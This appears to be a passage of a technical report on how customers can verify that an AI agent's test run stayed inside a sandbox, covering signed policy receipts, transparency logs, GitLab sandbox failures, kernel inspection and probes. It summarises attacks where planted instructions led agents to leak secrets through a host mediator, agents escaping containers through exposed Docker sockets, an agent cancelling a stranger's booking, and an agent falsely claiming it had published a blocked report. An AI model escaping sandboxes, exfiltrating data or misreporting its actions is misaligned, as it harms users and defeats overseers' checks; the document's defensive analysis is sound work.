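Here *W* is the writable workspace, *R* is the set of read-only paths (the paper uses a different symbol) and *T* is the time limit. ⊆ means "contained in" and ∅ is the empty set, so the third condition forbids all network access. The sandbox turns the first two conditions into a Landlock ruleset, a list of paths with the kinds of access allowed on each. It enforces the third with a network namespace and the fourth with a watchdog process that kills the session when time runs out. A hash of the Landlock ruleset would therefore cover only the first two conditions,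 and it would stay the same even if the launcher failed to create the network namespace.

For the test run, a fuller record would include these items:

| Item | What could go wrong without it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved rules | /work could be a link to another directory, or the mirror's name could lead to another server | Final paths, access rights, addresses, ports and resource limits |
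| Mounts | The tests could see or alter an extra host directory | Every mount, with its source and read-only setting |
| Filter program | A profile name could stand for different system calls | A hash of the seccomp instructions |
| Image | The sandbox could contain an altered library or test runner | The digest of the container or virtual machine image |
| Kernel | The kernel could lack a feature or a security fix | A hash of the kernel build, and its settings |
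| Sandbox software and proxy | A faulty version could translate the policy wrongly | Hashes of both programs, and the proxy's rules |
| Command | The sandbox could have run something other than the tests | The program, its arguments, working directory and relevant environment variables |
| Process identity | The settings could belong to another process | Process number, start time, boot identifier and namespace identifiers |
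| Nonce | The operator could send evidence from an earlier run | The unpredictable number that the customer supplied |

The process number needs a start time and a boot identifier because Linux reuses process numbers. Number 4120 may belong to the test suite in the morning and a different program in the afternoon. Namespace identifiers help distinguish the tests from other processes running at the same time.

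A single hash of the whole table would be awkward to use, because the nonce and the process identity make it different for every run. The customer could never keep a list of accepted values. It is better to split the record. Let *S* contain the items that stay the same between runs, such as the image, the kernel, the filter program and the rules. The operator computes

*C* = SHA-256(JCS(*S*))

and signs a message that contains *C*, a hash of the command, the process identity and the nonce. The customer can compare *C* with a reference value and check the other items individually.

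Farley's standard receipt has a timestamp but no nonce, although the draft allows developers to add one. The operator chooses the timestamp, so it can be wrong. A nonce establishes the earliest time the receipt could have been signed. To establish the latest, the operator can submit the receipt to Rekor, a public log run by the Sigstore project. Rekor's own signed timestamp shows that the receipt existed by then.

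A single record still covers only one moment. TheHiveryIQ's *PBS · Continuous Environment Integrity*, a vendor's proposal, starts with a signed manifest that includes digests of the container, the kernel modules and the outbound network rules. The system then signs new measurements at fixed intervals and links each one to the last. In a twenty-minute test run, these measurements could show that the operator had loosened a network rule halfway through and left it that way. They could miss a change that the operator reversed before the next measurement, so the customer would also want a record of every change.

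### Hashing the written policy or the effective restrictions

Hashing the written policy is practical because the customer can compute the hash before the run. Both parties can read the text, agree on it and use the same digest on many hosts. But the hash would be the same even if the launcher loaded the wrong file or the host's kernel couldn't enforce every rule.

A hash of the effective restrictions can reveal these failures. If the launcher skips the Landlock rules because the kernel doesn't support them, the record omits those rules and the hash changes. But the hash can also change for harmless reasons. One host may keep the workspace at /srv/job-81 and another at /srv/job-82 before mounting it as /work, or the package mirror may have a new network address. Sandbox software can replace such details with fixed labels before hashing, but someone has to decide which details are harmless.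 Ignoring the mirror's address would prevent false alarms when it changes, but the hash would no longer reveal a connection to the wrong server.

Some kernel restrictions are hard to inspect. An inspector can list the mounts through /proc, but Landlock is harder to check. It has system calls to create a ruleset, add rules and apply them, but none to read back the rules of a running process. A launcher can therefore record the Landlock rules it submitted and whether the kernel accepted them, but it can't get an independent copy from the kernel. A compiled seccomp filter is a list of numeric instructions that few customers could review.

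Some tools already distinguish the requested limits from the available ones. The *hanzo_sandbox* library has one data type for the policy and another, EffectiveProtection, for what the sandbox can enforce after checking the operating system's features. *vetto 0.2.7*, an agent sandbox, has a command that tests the running kernel for Landlock, namespaces and seccomp and reports the level of protection it has chosen. Adding such results to a signed record would show when a kernel feature is missing. But the results describe only what the host can do, and a launcher could still fail to use an available feature.

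For the test run, the operator should record hashes of both the written policy and the effective restrictions. The customer needs the policy to judge whether the limits are adequate, and the restrictions to judge whether the launcher applied them. To connect the two, the customer could run the same version of the sandbox software on the agreed policy and compare the hash of the resulting settings with the operator's. This works only if the software always produces the same settings from the same policy, with host-specific details kept separate. The operator should also send the full list of settings with its hash, so that if the hashes don't match, the customer can find out whether the cause is a different directory name or a missing network rule.

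## What a signed policy hash establishes

Suppose the operator sends the customer a receipt along with the test results. The signature verifies, the policy digest matches the policy both parties agreed on before the run, and the hashed policy contains all the sandbox rules, though Farley's format doesn't require it to. The customer can conclude that the sandbox confined the tests only if six separate claims are true.

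| Claim | What supports it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The holder of the operator's key signed these bytes | The signature, checked with a public key from outside the receipt | An intruder may hold a copy of the key |
| The digest in those bytes identifies policy *P* | The policy files, from which the customer recomputes the digest | The operator may have used a different policy for the run |
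| The sandbox software loaded *P* | The operator's word | The launcher may have read another file |
| *P* governed the process that ran the tests | The operator's word | The launcher may have confined a different process, or none |
| *P* was adequate for the task | A person's judgement after reading *P* | A service that *P* allows may accept stolen data |
| *P* held until the last test process exited | The operator's word | The operator may have loosened a network rule after five minutes |

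With the signature alone, a verifier can authenticate the claim about the policy hash but hasn't verified which policy the hash belongs to. Verifying that also requires the policy files. *Canonical Payload Binding* (Mih and Sokolov, 2026) makes the same distinction for signed hashes in general.

A signed policy hash does not prove that the kernel loaded that policy, because hashing a file and loading it are separate operations. A program can hash strict.json, sign that hash, and give the kernel the rules from loose.json. Every check the customer can make on the receipt will still succeed.

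### Whose key signed the receipt

Farley's rule is not to trust a key enclosed in the receipt. The customer can instead fetch the operator's key from a web address whose security certificate confirms the domain, or store the key when they sign their contract with the operator.

*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) takes a different approach for a similar record. (SCITT is a standard design for logs of signed statements.) The profile includes the public key in the signed envelope but treats it only as a claim of identity. The checking software reports which key made the signature, and the customer decides separately whether that key belongs to the operator. Both methods depend on information the customer got outside the record.

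A stolen key casts doubt on old receipts as well as new ones. The thief can write any date into a receipt, so the customer can't use timestamps to tell genuine receipts from forgeries.

### The operator as its own witness

The operator's software writes and signs the value of the sandbox_state field, so "enabled" is self-attestation, meaning a party's statement about itself with no independent support. Farley, however, describes the field as a way for auditors to verify that an agent acted inside a sandbox.

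Farley's analysis of another optional field, called evidence, explains what independent support would require. This field lists the grounds for a decision, such as a successful compliance check, and names an authority for each. The receipt's signer controls the whole list, including those names. A customer may count an entry as independent only if it meets four conditions:

1. The entry has its own signature from the named authority.
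2. The customer obtained the authority's public key from outside the receipt, and the key's identifier matches the one in the entry.
3. The customer has reason to believe that the operator doesn't control that key.
4. The signature verifies over the entry's claim.

The third condition stops an operator from vouching for itself with a second key. Checking that the two keys differ isn't enough, because anyone can create as many keys as they like.

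The sandbox_state field has no place for an outside signature. An operator could add an evidence entry in which an auditor confirms the integrity of the host, but the auditor's signature wouldn't cover the tool, the decision or the policy digest. The operator could therefore attach the same entry to every receipt, as the draft allows. The customer would have to judge whether an inspection in June is still useful evidence about a test run in October.

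### A decision mistaken for an execution

Section 2.2 of the draft ties sandbox_state to the decision, but section 9.8 ties it to the post-execution receipt. The difference matters because the gateway makes its decision before the sandboxed process starts. Suppose the gateway allows the test run at 9:00:00 and the launcher starts the tests two seconds later. At 9:00:00 the test process doesn't exist, so "enabled" can only mean that a sandbox was ready or that the gateway itself was running in one. If the launcher then fails to create the network namespace, the tests run with open network access. "Enabled" would then be false as a statement about the run, though it may still be true about the moment of the decision. An operator accused of misleading the customer could defend the receipt by saying that it described the decision.

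The inconsistency can also cause a verifier to misread a receipt. Section 9.8 uses the presence of sandbox_state to distinguish a post-execution receipt from a decision receipt, but section 2.2 allows the field in any receipt. A gateway that follows section 2.2 could add "enabled" to an "allow" decision, and a verifier that follows section 9.8 would then treat the decision as evidence that the tests ran. Farley wrote section 9.8 to prevent that mistake. It also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that the gateway blocked an action because no execution receipt exists.

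Other drafts record decisions and outcomes separately. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) covers only the decision, which it ties to the exact bytes of the request. Mih's records cover what happened next. An action has the status "dispatched" if the operator's software sent it but received no result, and "confirmed" only if the record includes a hash of the response. The record is also graded "gate_executed" if the gate carried out the action and observed it directly, or "runtime_claimed" if the gate relied on a report from the program that carried it out.

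For the test run, a confirmed record would contain a hash of the test output, tying it to the results the customer received. It wouldn't show where the tests ran, because an operator who ran them outside the sandbox would also have output to hash. Mih acknowledges that "confirmed" means only that the operator's software observed certain bytes. Stronger evidence about the host doesn't replace an execution record. Morrow and Sogomonian note in *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* that attestation can show a system was trustworthy at one moment without showing that it performed a particular action.

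### Replayed receipts and outdated policies

An operator can also present a genuine receipt for the wrong run. Suppose the operator runs the tests in the sandbox on Monday, then reruns them outside it on Tuesday. If the receipt contains only the tool's name, the decision and the policy digest, the operator can send Monday's receipt with Tuesday's results.

Farley recommends that verifiers reject receipts more than 24 hours old, but Monday's receipt would pass that test. The limit is also meant for receipts presented as proof of a current permission. Farley advises against any age limit for audits of past decisions, because it would reject every older record. The customer is auditing a past run, so the signed payload needs to include something specific to that run. A nonce that the customer supplied just before the run would work, as would a hash of the test output if the output differs between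 runs.

A digest may also match an outdated policy, one that the operator published but has since replaced, perhaps because it had a flaw. Farley therefore requires verifiers to compare the digest with the policy currently in force. That rule makes sense for a live permission but can mislead an auditor. If the operator tightens its policy the day after a run, the run's receipt will fail the comparison even if it is accurate. The customer should compare the digest with the policy that applied to the run, using a copy saved beforehand, since the operator also controls the web page that lists its current policy.

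### Receipts missing from the end of a chain

Linking receipts by their hashes exposes a deletion from the middle of a chain, but not from the end. If an operator deletes the last three of 40 receipts, the remaining 37 still have valid signatures and unbroken links, and nothing in them shows how many there should be. Farley considers this the most important omission to guard against, because the receipt an operator would most like to hide is usually the latest. In the test run, that might be a receipt for a change of policy halfway through.

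To detect the deletion, the customer needs a signed statement of the chain's length and its last hash at a known time, such as

(*n*, *h*) = (40, hash of receipt 40).

A customer who holds this pair and receives only 37 receipts knows that three are missing. The pair must be kept where the operator can't alter it, because an operator who can delete the receipts can also delete a pair stored beside them. The customer could ask for the pair by email at the end of each run. The pair protects only the receipts that exist at that point, so the operator could still drop any added later. Farley says a verifier without such a pair must not report the chain as complete.

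### What a transparency log adds

The keeper of a transparency log can add entries to it, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The best-known examples list the certificates that identify websites. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extend the idea to signed statements of any kind. The Internet Engineering Task Force published this architecture, known as SCITT, as a proposed standard in June 2026.

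In the test run, it would work as follows:

1. The operator signs a statement and submits it to a log service. The statement can consist of a hash, so confidential details need not leave the operator.
2. The service checks the signature and applies its published admission rules.
3. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a signed proof of registration. (SCITT calls this proof a receipt too, but it comes from the log service and not from the operator.)
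4. The customer checks the proof with the service's public key, without having to contact the service.

Many logs use a Merkle tree, which combines all the entries into a single hash. With *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining bytes, the service computes a hash for each entry *e* and then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left:

leaf = *H*(0x00 ‖ *e*)

parent = *H*(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

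Changing any entry changes the root. To check that an entry is in the log, the customer needs only the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, which is three hashes for a log of eight entries and about 20 for a log of a million.

Registration, like an entry in Rekor, sets the latest time the receipt could have been written. An operator can't wait for a dispute, write a favourable receipt and pass it off as one registered on the day of the run. It also can't remove a registered receipt unnoticed, because the customer's proof would no longer match the log. Registration also limits the damage from a stolen key, because the thief can't backdate forged receipts in the log to before the theft.

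Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, an individual draft from April, applies this design to agents. The operator signs one record for each important action, and an independent custodian keeps the log. Each agent has its own chain of numbered records. For record *n*, the chain hash is

*c*ₙ = *H*(*H*(payloadₙ) ‖ *c*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *t*ₙ ‖ *a*),

where *t*ₙ is the time of the action and *a* identifies the agent. The custodian rejects a record if its number or link doesn't follow from the previous one, or if the operator's software captured it more than 300 seconds before submission. Because the custodian holds the chain, the operator can't cut off its end. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, also proposes registration as an answer to truncation.

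A log can't contain a record that the operator never submitted, and a gap in the numbering reveals a missing record only if that record had already received a number. If the software that captures records ignores an unsandboxed run, the next run gets the next number. Emirdag argues that a gap would reveal suppressed records even if an attacker controlled this software. But in one of the two arrangements that Emirdag permits, the custodian assigns the numbers when records arrive, so a record that never arrives can't leave a gap.

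An operator following Emirdag's rules might also not have to record the test run. The draft requires records of "material" actions, such as payments, contracts, access to regulated data and hard-to-undo changes to outside systems. It advises operators to include any autonomous action with externally observable consequences, but tests that write only to /work may have none. A customer who wants every run logged should put that in the contract.

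Birkholz and colleagues state that registration proves only that the issuer produced a statement, so a registered statement can still be false. If the operator signs "enabled" for tests that ran without a sandbox, the log will preserve that false statement with an accurate registration time. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026) acknowledges that, similarly, a registered authorization doesn't show that anyone performed the required checks before a given payment. The order of entries can also mislead, because operators may not submit statements in the order they signed them.

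### Different histories for different verifiers

An operator could keep two chains of receipts, one that includes a run in which the sandbox failed and one that omits it, and show the first to its insurer and the second to its customer. Both chains have valid signatures and links, so neither the insurer nor the customer can detect the discrepancy alone. Farley acknowledges that the receipts draft provides no way to detect it.

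A shared log solves this problem only if everyone sees the same log. SCITT requires the service to keep a single sequence of entries, but a dishonest service could build two trees and sign both roots. The customer's proof of registration would verify against one root and the insurer's against the other.

Someone has to compare the roots to expose the fork. If the service has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, the pair proves that it cheated. If one log is longer, the service must be able to prove that the longer log begins with all the entries of the shorter one, in the same order. Customers can exchange roots directly or rely on witnesses, independent parties that check each new root against the last one they saw before signing it themselves.

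Emirdag writes that SCITT guarantees that two parties can't see different versions of an agent's history. In the draft's security section, he acknowledges that this depends on a custodian who is honest and independent of the operator. If the operator and the custodian collude, they can invent, suppress or change records, and anyone who relies on that service alone can't detect it. SCITT allows the operator to register the same statement with several services, so a customer could ask for proofs from two that are independent of each other and of the operator.

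### When an enforced policy permits the harm

The tests could do harm within the limits *P* sets even if the customer could establish every other claim in the table: that the sandbox software loaded *P*, applied it to the tests and kept it in force until the end.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) describes a personal agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation while trying to book a gym class. The agent had permission to use the booking service, and neither its own permissions nor the service stopped it from changing other people's bookings. CoSAI classes this as a failure of authority, not of containment, and argues that no isolation boundary would have prevented it. The agent could have done the same even if a signed digest of its policy had been correct in every respect.

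In the test run, the rule "connect only to the mirror" has the same weakness. If the sandbox holds a token that lets the customer publish packages to the mirror, a poisoned package can use the token without breaking the rule. CoSAI recommends limiting each action by who requests it, what it does, which resource it affects and under what conditions. It also advises operators to treat every permitted connection as a possible way for data to leave, including the agent's connection to its own model.

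A policy can become inadequate even if its text doesn't change. The company that runs the mirror may add an upload function, or a researcher may find a flaw in a service that the policy allows. The digest stays the same, so a customer who approved the policy in June has to review it again when its surroundings change. The customer also has to consider what a capable agent might attempt, such as a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI examined in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

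### The case for receipts

Receipts are still a clear improvement on the usual alternative, a log that the operator keeps and can edit. Farley's main argument for them is that a dishonest operator, or an intruder, can change or delete entries in such a log without anyone noticing. A customer who has a copy of a signed receipt can detect any later change to the operator's version. CoSAI similarly notes that keeping a log out of the agent's reach makes it harder to tamper with, but the reader must still trust whoever stores it. Signatures, linked hashes and independently published checkpoints let the reader detect tampering without that trust.

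The policy digest in a receipt also commits the operator to particular paths, servers and limits, which makes the claim easier to disprove than "We run everything in a secure sandbox." It can help customers catch honest mistakes too. If the gateway was still using last month's policy, it will normally sign last month's digest, and the customer can spot the error the same day.

Records of refusals are also useful. Mih requires a record for every outcome, including blocked and failed actions, because a history of only successes can't show that the controls ever stopped anything. If a customer sees that the gateway refused a forbidden tool last week, they have some evidence that its rules work, but only as far as they trust the operator's record.

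A signed policy hash may be most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the customer's source code appears online three months after the test run, and a network provider's records show that the tests contacted an unlisted server. The operator can't say it promised only a looser policy, because the customer holds a signed and registered receipt that names the strict one. The receipt didn't prevent or reveal the theft, but together with the provider's records, it shows that the operator's key signed a statement about the run that the records contradict. If the contract makes the operator responsible for what its key signs, the customer has grounds for a legal claim, whether the cause was a lie, a mistake or a stolen key.

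## When the host is misconfigured

An operator can sign a receipt for a strict policy without knowing that the tests ran with no sandbox. GitLab, whose software stores source code and runs automated jobs on it, documents how its own sandbox can stop running while the work continues.

An agent on GitLab's platform works in a flow, a job that a program called a runner executes. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the job wraps the flow in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime if the container image includes that software and the job can create user and mount namespaces. If either condition fails, the flow runs without the sandbox by default, and the job log shows a warning. The network policy then has no effect, so the flow can reach any server the runner can reach. In a guide to testing the sandbox, GitLab tells operators that a flow can run normally without being protected.

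A setting introduced in GitLab 19.6 makes the job fail instead. An administrator or the owner of a top-level group can turn it on, and projects can't turn it off in their own configuration files.

### What a receipt would show in each case

Suppose the operator in the running example uses this platform and signs a receipt that contains only a hash of the sandbox's settings file. In GitLab's sample log, the job finds sandbox-runtime and writes the settings file before testing whether it can create a sandbox. The file and its hash, *h*, are therefore the same whether the test passes or fails.

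| Case | What happens to the tests | Hash in the receipt |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox starts | They run confined | *h* |
| The job can't create namespaces (default setting) | They run unconfined | *h* |
| The job can't create namespaces (sandbox required) | They don't run | *h*, if the operator signs before the launch |
| The project supplies its own sandbox command (sandbox required) | They run under whatever that command does | *h* |

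The last row reflects a caveat in GitLab's documentation that the requirement cannot guarantee isolation for projects that use a custom image or run a setup script before the flow. The requirement checks for a command named srt, which normally starts sandbox-runtime, but these projects control which program has that name. To rule out this case, the customer needs the image's digest, the text of any setup script, and evidence that the requirement was on for that job.

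Hashing the project's configuration file instead would cause a different problem, because GitLab combines that file with an administrator's settings. In "flexible" mode it adds the project's allowed domains to the administrator's list, and in "strict" mode it ignores them. It also reads the file only from the project's default branch, so a tighter policy on another branch has no effect until someone merges it. So the customer could hold a correct hash of a file that GitLab never applied. One optional line in the file stands for a list of more than a hundred domains, which GitLab warns could be used to steal data. If GitLab changed that list, the file's hash would stay the same.

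### How the restrictions come to differ from the policy

The simplest mismatch is a sandbox that never starts. Restrictions can also apply to the wrong process. According to GitLab, a project's setup script runs outside the sandbox, with access to the tokens of the user who triggered the flow. GitLab's example script installs a project's Python packages. In the test run, a poisoned package could run its code before the sandbox existed and steal those tokens. Even if the sandbox then confined the tests perfectly, an accurate record of it would not cover the theft. GitLab advises operators to require a security reviewer's approval for changes to the setup script.

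Host settings can weaken or disable a sandbox even when the policy and the software stay the same. Debian warns that its switch for disabling unprivileged user namespaces also stops bubblewrap from building a sandbox, and therefore stops sandbox-runtime too. If a kernel is built without one of the namespace types, bubblewrap can't provide the matching feature. The forum post *'sandbox = true' requires Linux user namespaces, what gives?* reports that Talos Linux, an operating system for Kubernetes clusters, sets the limit on user namespaces to zero by default.

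Administrators choose these settings to protect the kernel, so a more secure host can leave an agent less confined. For example, GitLab offers a hardened image that runs as an ordinary user instead of root. The image's sandbox needs unprivileged user namespaces, so on a host that forbids them, the flow runs without a sandbox by default.

Fixing that problem can create another. In GitLab's *Docs feedback*, a user describes a runner on which a container-building tool could not create a user namespace. The user found that it worked if the container ran in privileged mode, which the report advises against, or with its seccomp and AppArmor restrictions switched off. Either change may let an inner sandbox start, but it weakens the container around it. The inner sandbox's policy file, and therefore the file's hash, doesn't change.

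Mounts can undo a restriction in the same way, for example when an operator mounts Docker's control socket into a container. In March 2026, before the release of stronger models, Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reported that agents in the SandboxEscapeBench benchmark escaped through exposed Docker sockets, writable host mounts and privileged containers, but not through kernel-level exploits.

Finally, a program outside the sandbox can do what the policy was meant to prevent, even when every restriction holds. It may be a proxy that forwards the agent's requests, or a developer's editor that later runs a file the agent wrote.

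### How delivery through the host reopened a closed route

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested what happens when a sandbox blocks the network but the agent has a legitimate report to send. Some configurations included a mediator, a program on the host that sent the agent's requests to approved services. The attacker planted instructions for the agent to include a secret in the report.

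One experiment combined NVIDIA's OpenShell with SafeAgents, a guard that inspects the model's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. It covered six attack tasks and two ordinary tasks, each run twice in each of five configurations, for a total of 80 runs.

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs | Valid attack runs, out of 12 | Ordinary runs completed, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither restriction | 10 | 12 | 4 |
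| SafeAgents only | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| OpenShell only | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Both, without the mediator | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Both, with the mediator | 2 | 7 | 4 |

OpenShell stopped the attacks but also blocked the legitimate uploads. The mediator restored those uploads, but in both runs of one attack task it also delivered the agent's entire environment-variable file in encoded form, because it checked the request's destination but not its contents. The sandbox denied network access throughout, so a receipt with a hash of its policy would have been fully accurate despite the leak.

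Twelve attack runs have no score because the language model that SafeAgents uses as a judge returned unusable answers. If all twelve had been harmful, the total number of harmful runs would have been 8 for SafeAgents alone, 3 for SafeAgents and OpenShell together without the mediator, and 7 for the two together with it. The zero for the two together without the mediator is therefore less certain than the zero for OpenShell alone, where every run was valid.

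A separate experiment with 300 runs and a simpler guard produced a similar pattern. With the sandbox alone, none of the 36 attack runs caused harm, but only 12 of the 24 ordinary runs succeeded. With the guard and mediator added, all 24 ordinary runs succeeded, but 4 of the 36 attack runs caused harm. Singh and Srinivasa wrote the tasks and the mediator themselves and used one model, so the counts don't show how often real deployments fail this way.

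They then tried checking the contents of each request. A rule that accepted only exact approved messages stopped both attack runs but rejected both ordinary reports, because the agent had written a line break in a different form. A more tolerant rule accepted both ordinary reports and still stopped both attacks, but it covered only one fixed message, so it doesn't solve the problem for reports whose contents vary. After each of the four refusals under the exact rule, the agent claimed that it had published its report, so a customer can't rely on the agent's account of what the sandbox allowed.

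In the test run, the proxy to the package mirror acts as the mediator and decides what leaves the host, so a digest that omits the proxy's rules doesn't cover how that decision is made.

### Names and the objects behind them

A policy digest covers the path string `/work`, but not the directory it resolves to. A symbolic link can make the path resolve to another directory, and a hard link can give one file two names. Two hosts can load policies with the same hash and grant access to different files. Mounts and Landlock rules apply to whatever directory the path resolved to when the launcher set them up, so a mistake at that point lasts for the whole run.

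Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many recent exploits against coding agents to checks that approve a name, which a later step turns into an object that nobody checked. The name may be a file path or a command whose options change what the program does. A repository can contain settings that make a version-control tool run other programs. A person's approval has the same weakness if the file it refers to changes before the agent uses the approval.

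Commey built a system called Zero-Trust Agent Cells to close the gap. The agent runs in a kernel sandbox with no direct access to workspace files or the network, and sends every request to a broker, a trusted program outside the sandbox. The broker identifies the object a request refers to, applies the policy to it, and checks that it is still the same object when carrying out the request. Any program the broker starts runs in another sandbox, with rules generated from the same policy.

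He tested the system with 74 scripted attacks. For each one, he used a separate check for the actual effect, such as a changed file or a secret arriving at a server, instead of relying on the broker's report.

| Configuration | Successful attacks, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 74 |
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 |
| The same list, plus a sandbox around each command | 56 |
| Broker, without the sandbox around the agent | 12 |
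| Full system | 2 |

The full system also held 14 attacks for a human reviewer. The two attacks that succeeded hid a secret in traffic to an approved server, much like the attack that got past Singh and Srinivasa's mediator.

Commey based the command sandbox in the third row on those in current products. It limited writes to the workspace and a temporary directory and blocked the network, but did not confine the agent's own process. All ten attacks in which that process acted directly therefore succeeded, as did all eight that left a file in the workspace for a tool outside the sandbox to use later. The example policy allows writes to /work, so it permits such files unless the operator adds a rule for each one. Commey notes that no list of such rules can cover everything, since a developer may later run an ordinary test that the agent edited.

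The broker's protection limits the work an agent can do. The full system completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with 8 requests for approval, but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. The system doesn't let programs start other programs, which would rule out many test suites. The prototype runs only on macOS, and Commey expects a Linux version to be harder because Landlock can't exclude individual files inside a permitted directory. He wrote both the defence and the attacks, and his command sandbox only approximates the commercial ones.

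Commey found eight flaws in his own system while building the tests, and seven were mismatches between a name and the object it referred to. In one, the broker copied a file's name into the generated sandbox rules without treating the name as plain text, so a specially chosen name could make the sandbox allow more access. Such a name would have changed a hash of the generated rules but not a hash of the written policy.

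A record can identify the object as well as the name, but no single identifier works in every case. On Linux, a device number and an inode number (the filesystem's number for a file) together identify one file on one running host. They mean nothing on another host, so the customer can't agree on them in advance. A hash of the contents works on any host but changes with every edit. For /work, the operator could record the path, the two numbers and a hash of the contents at the start of the run. For system libraries, which the tests can't change, the image digest is enough.

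### Refusing to run without the sandbox

Under GitLab's requirement, a job that would have run unconfined fails instead, and the customer will notice. Windmill, a platform for running scripts and workflows, has a similar safeguard. According to Windmill's *Security and process isolation*, if an operator turns on process isolation and the host can't create the namespaces, the worker that would run the jobs stops at startup with an error. The error message lists possible fixes, including privileged mode for Docker, which may weaken the surrounding container.

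Like any test of what a host can do, a successful startup doesn't show that the launcher applied the policy to a later job.

Refusing to run also means that every sandbox fault interrupts work. GitLab's *2026-06-03* (2026) describes an incident in which flows with the default configuration could not start while the sandbox was on. A change to that configuration had conflicted with the sandbox's proxy, which did not support a type of connection the flows needed. An operator facing a deadline might switch the sandbox off during such an incident, so each job's record should include whether the sandbox was required.

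GitLab also recommends limiting jobs' outbound traffic with a firewall on the runner's host or a network policy in the cluster. In the test run, a host firewall that allowed only the mirror would still block connections to other servers if the sandbox failed to start, but it wouldn't protect files outside /work.

### Admission rules

A cluster can reject an unsafe configuration before anything starts. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* does this for Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents' workloads. The cluster checks each request to create a sandbox against a set of rules and refuses it if any rule fails.

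The rules require every container in the sandbox to run under gVisor as a non-root user, with no Linux capabilities and with limits on memory and processor time. They forbid privileged mode, sharing the host's network and process namespaces, and mounting the host's directories, including the one that contains Docker's socket. They also cover the containers that run first to prepare the sandbox, so an operator can't confine the main program but leave a setup step privileged. These rules would catch several of the mistakes described above.

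The project's automated tests submit one acceptable configuration and 17 that each break a rule. In the published results, Kubernetes accepted the first and rejected the others. The tests run only the part of Kubernetes that receives requests, with no machines to run containers, so they show that the rules block bad configurations but don't test whether gVisor confines the code it runs.

The policy also applies only to requests for the project's own Sandbox type. An operator who runs the tests in an ordinary pod needs a separate rule for pods. The policy doesn't list permitted network destinations, so the "only the mirror" rule must be set elsewhere. An administrator must also bind the policy to the cluster after installing it, because Kubernetes doesn't enforce an unbound policy.

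To use admission rules as evidence, the customer would need the text of the rules, proof that they were active when the operator submitted the job, and a link between the accepted request and the process that ran the tests.

### Reading the restrictions back from the kernel

An inspector on the host can examine the test process. It can catch a launcher that skipped a step or loaded the wrong file, because it reads the kernel's current settings rather than the policy. How much it can read depends on the isolation mechanism.

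| Restriction | What the inspector can read | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces and mounts | Namespace identifiers, the list of mounts and their read-only settings | Whether the files in a mounted directory are the intended ones |
| Capabilities and no_new_privs | The process's capability sets and the flag | Nothing important for that process at that moment |
| Seccomp | Whether filters are active and, on recent kernels, how many | The filter's instructions, unless a privileged debugger extracts them on a kernel built to allow it |
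| Landlock | No list of rules | Which files and ports the rules cover |
| Control groups | The limits and the processes in the group | Earlier limits that the operator has since changed |
| Proxy rules | That a proxy process is running | Which destinations it allows, because the rules are in the proxy and not in the kernel |

The table's gaps affect two of the example's most important rules. An inspector can confirm that the tests have no direct network route, but must query the proxy to learn which servers it allows. The inspector can see that everything outside /work is read-only, but can't confirm that the second barrier, the Landlock grant, is in place.

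The inspector also has to choose the right process. It would raise a false alarm if it read the launcher's settings before the launcher applied the filters, and it would give false reassurance if it read a correctly confined helper while the tests ran in another process. The safest time to inspect is after the launcher has applied every restriction to the process that will become the test suite, but before the first test starts.

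Singh and Srinivasa recorded container settings before and after every run in their two main experiments. All 820 records, from 410 containers, showed the expected image, mounts and network. They acknowledge that these records came from local software they had to trust. Inspection from the same host can't solve the separate problem of a host that falsifies its own readings.

### Probes

A probe attempts something the policy forbids and checks that the attempt fails. It can test rules that an inspector can't read, including Landlock's, and it tests the combined effect of all the mechanisms. The operator could run a short series of probes inside the sandbox and then start the test suite from the same process, so the tests inherit the same restrictions.

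A failed attempt is informative only if it would have succeeded without the restriction. If a probe can't reach a server, the server may be offline. Commey therefore first ran all 74 attacks with no protection and confirmed that each one worked. In Singh and Srinivasa's 80-run experiment, one attack on a protected file never worked even with the permissive settings, so they don't count its failure under stricter settings as evidence of protection.

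For the test run, the operator could pair each probe with a control:

| Rule | Probe inside the sandbox | Control outside it | What the probe doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write only to /work | Create an empty file in the shared package cache | The same user can create the file | Other directories |
| Leave the agent's settings file alone | Open the file for writing without changing it | The same user can open it for writing | Other files that outside tools may run |
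| Connect only to the mirror | Contact a test server that the customer runs | The host can reach the server | Other protocols, and uploads to the mirror |
| Use at most 200 processes | Try to have 201 processes running at once | The same user can run 201 | Changes to the limit later in the run |

The first probe uses the package cache because the sandbox includes it as a read-only directory. A probe of a directory missing from the sandbox would also fail, but it wouldn't test the read-only setting on the directories that are present.

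Checking the effect is safer than relying on an error message. A customer who runs the test server can see whether a request arrived, whatever the probe reported. This check can still miss things. In another experiment, Singh and Srinivasa's software looked for a secret in several forms but missed three cases where the secret arrived in a form the researchers could still decode.

Repeating a probe adds less than it may seem to. If an attack fails in all *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate that remains consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

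*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Singh and Srinivasa give this limit as about 78% for two attempts, 19% for 14 and 8% for 36. The calculation applies to repeated attempts at the same tasks and doesn't cover different attacks. A kernel rule normally produces the same result each time, so trying a forbidden write a thousand times tests little more than trying it once. Trying the same file under another name could reveal a gap, as it did in Commey's own system. He reports that he kept finding new aliases as he extended his set of attacks. A passed probe is therefore evidence about the specific action and object tested, not about the whole policy.

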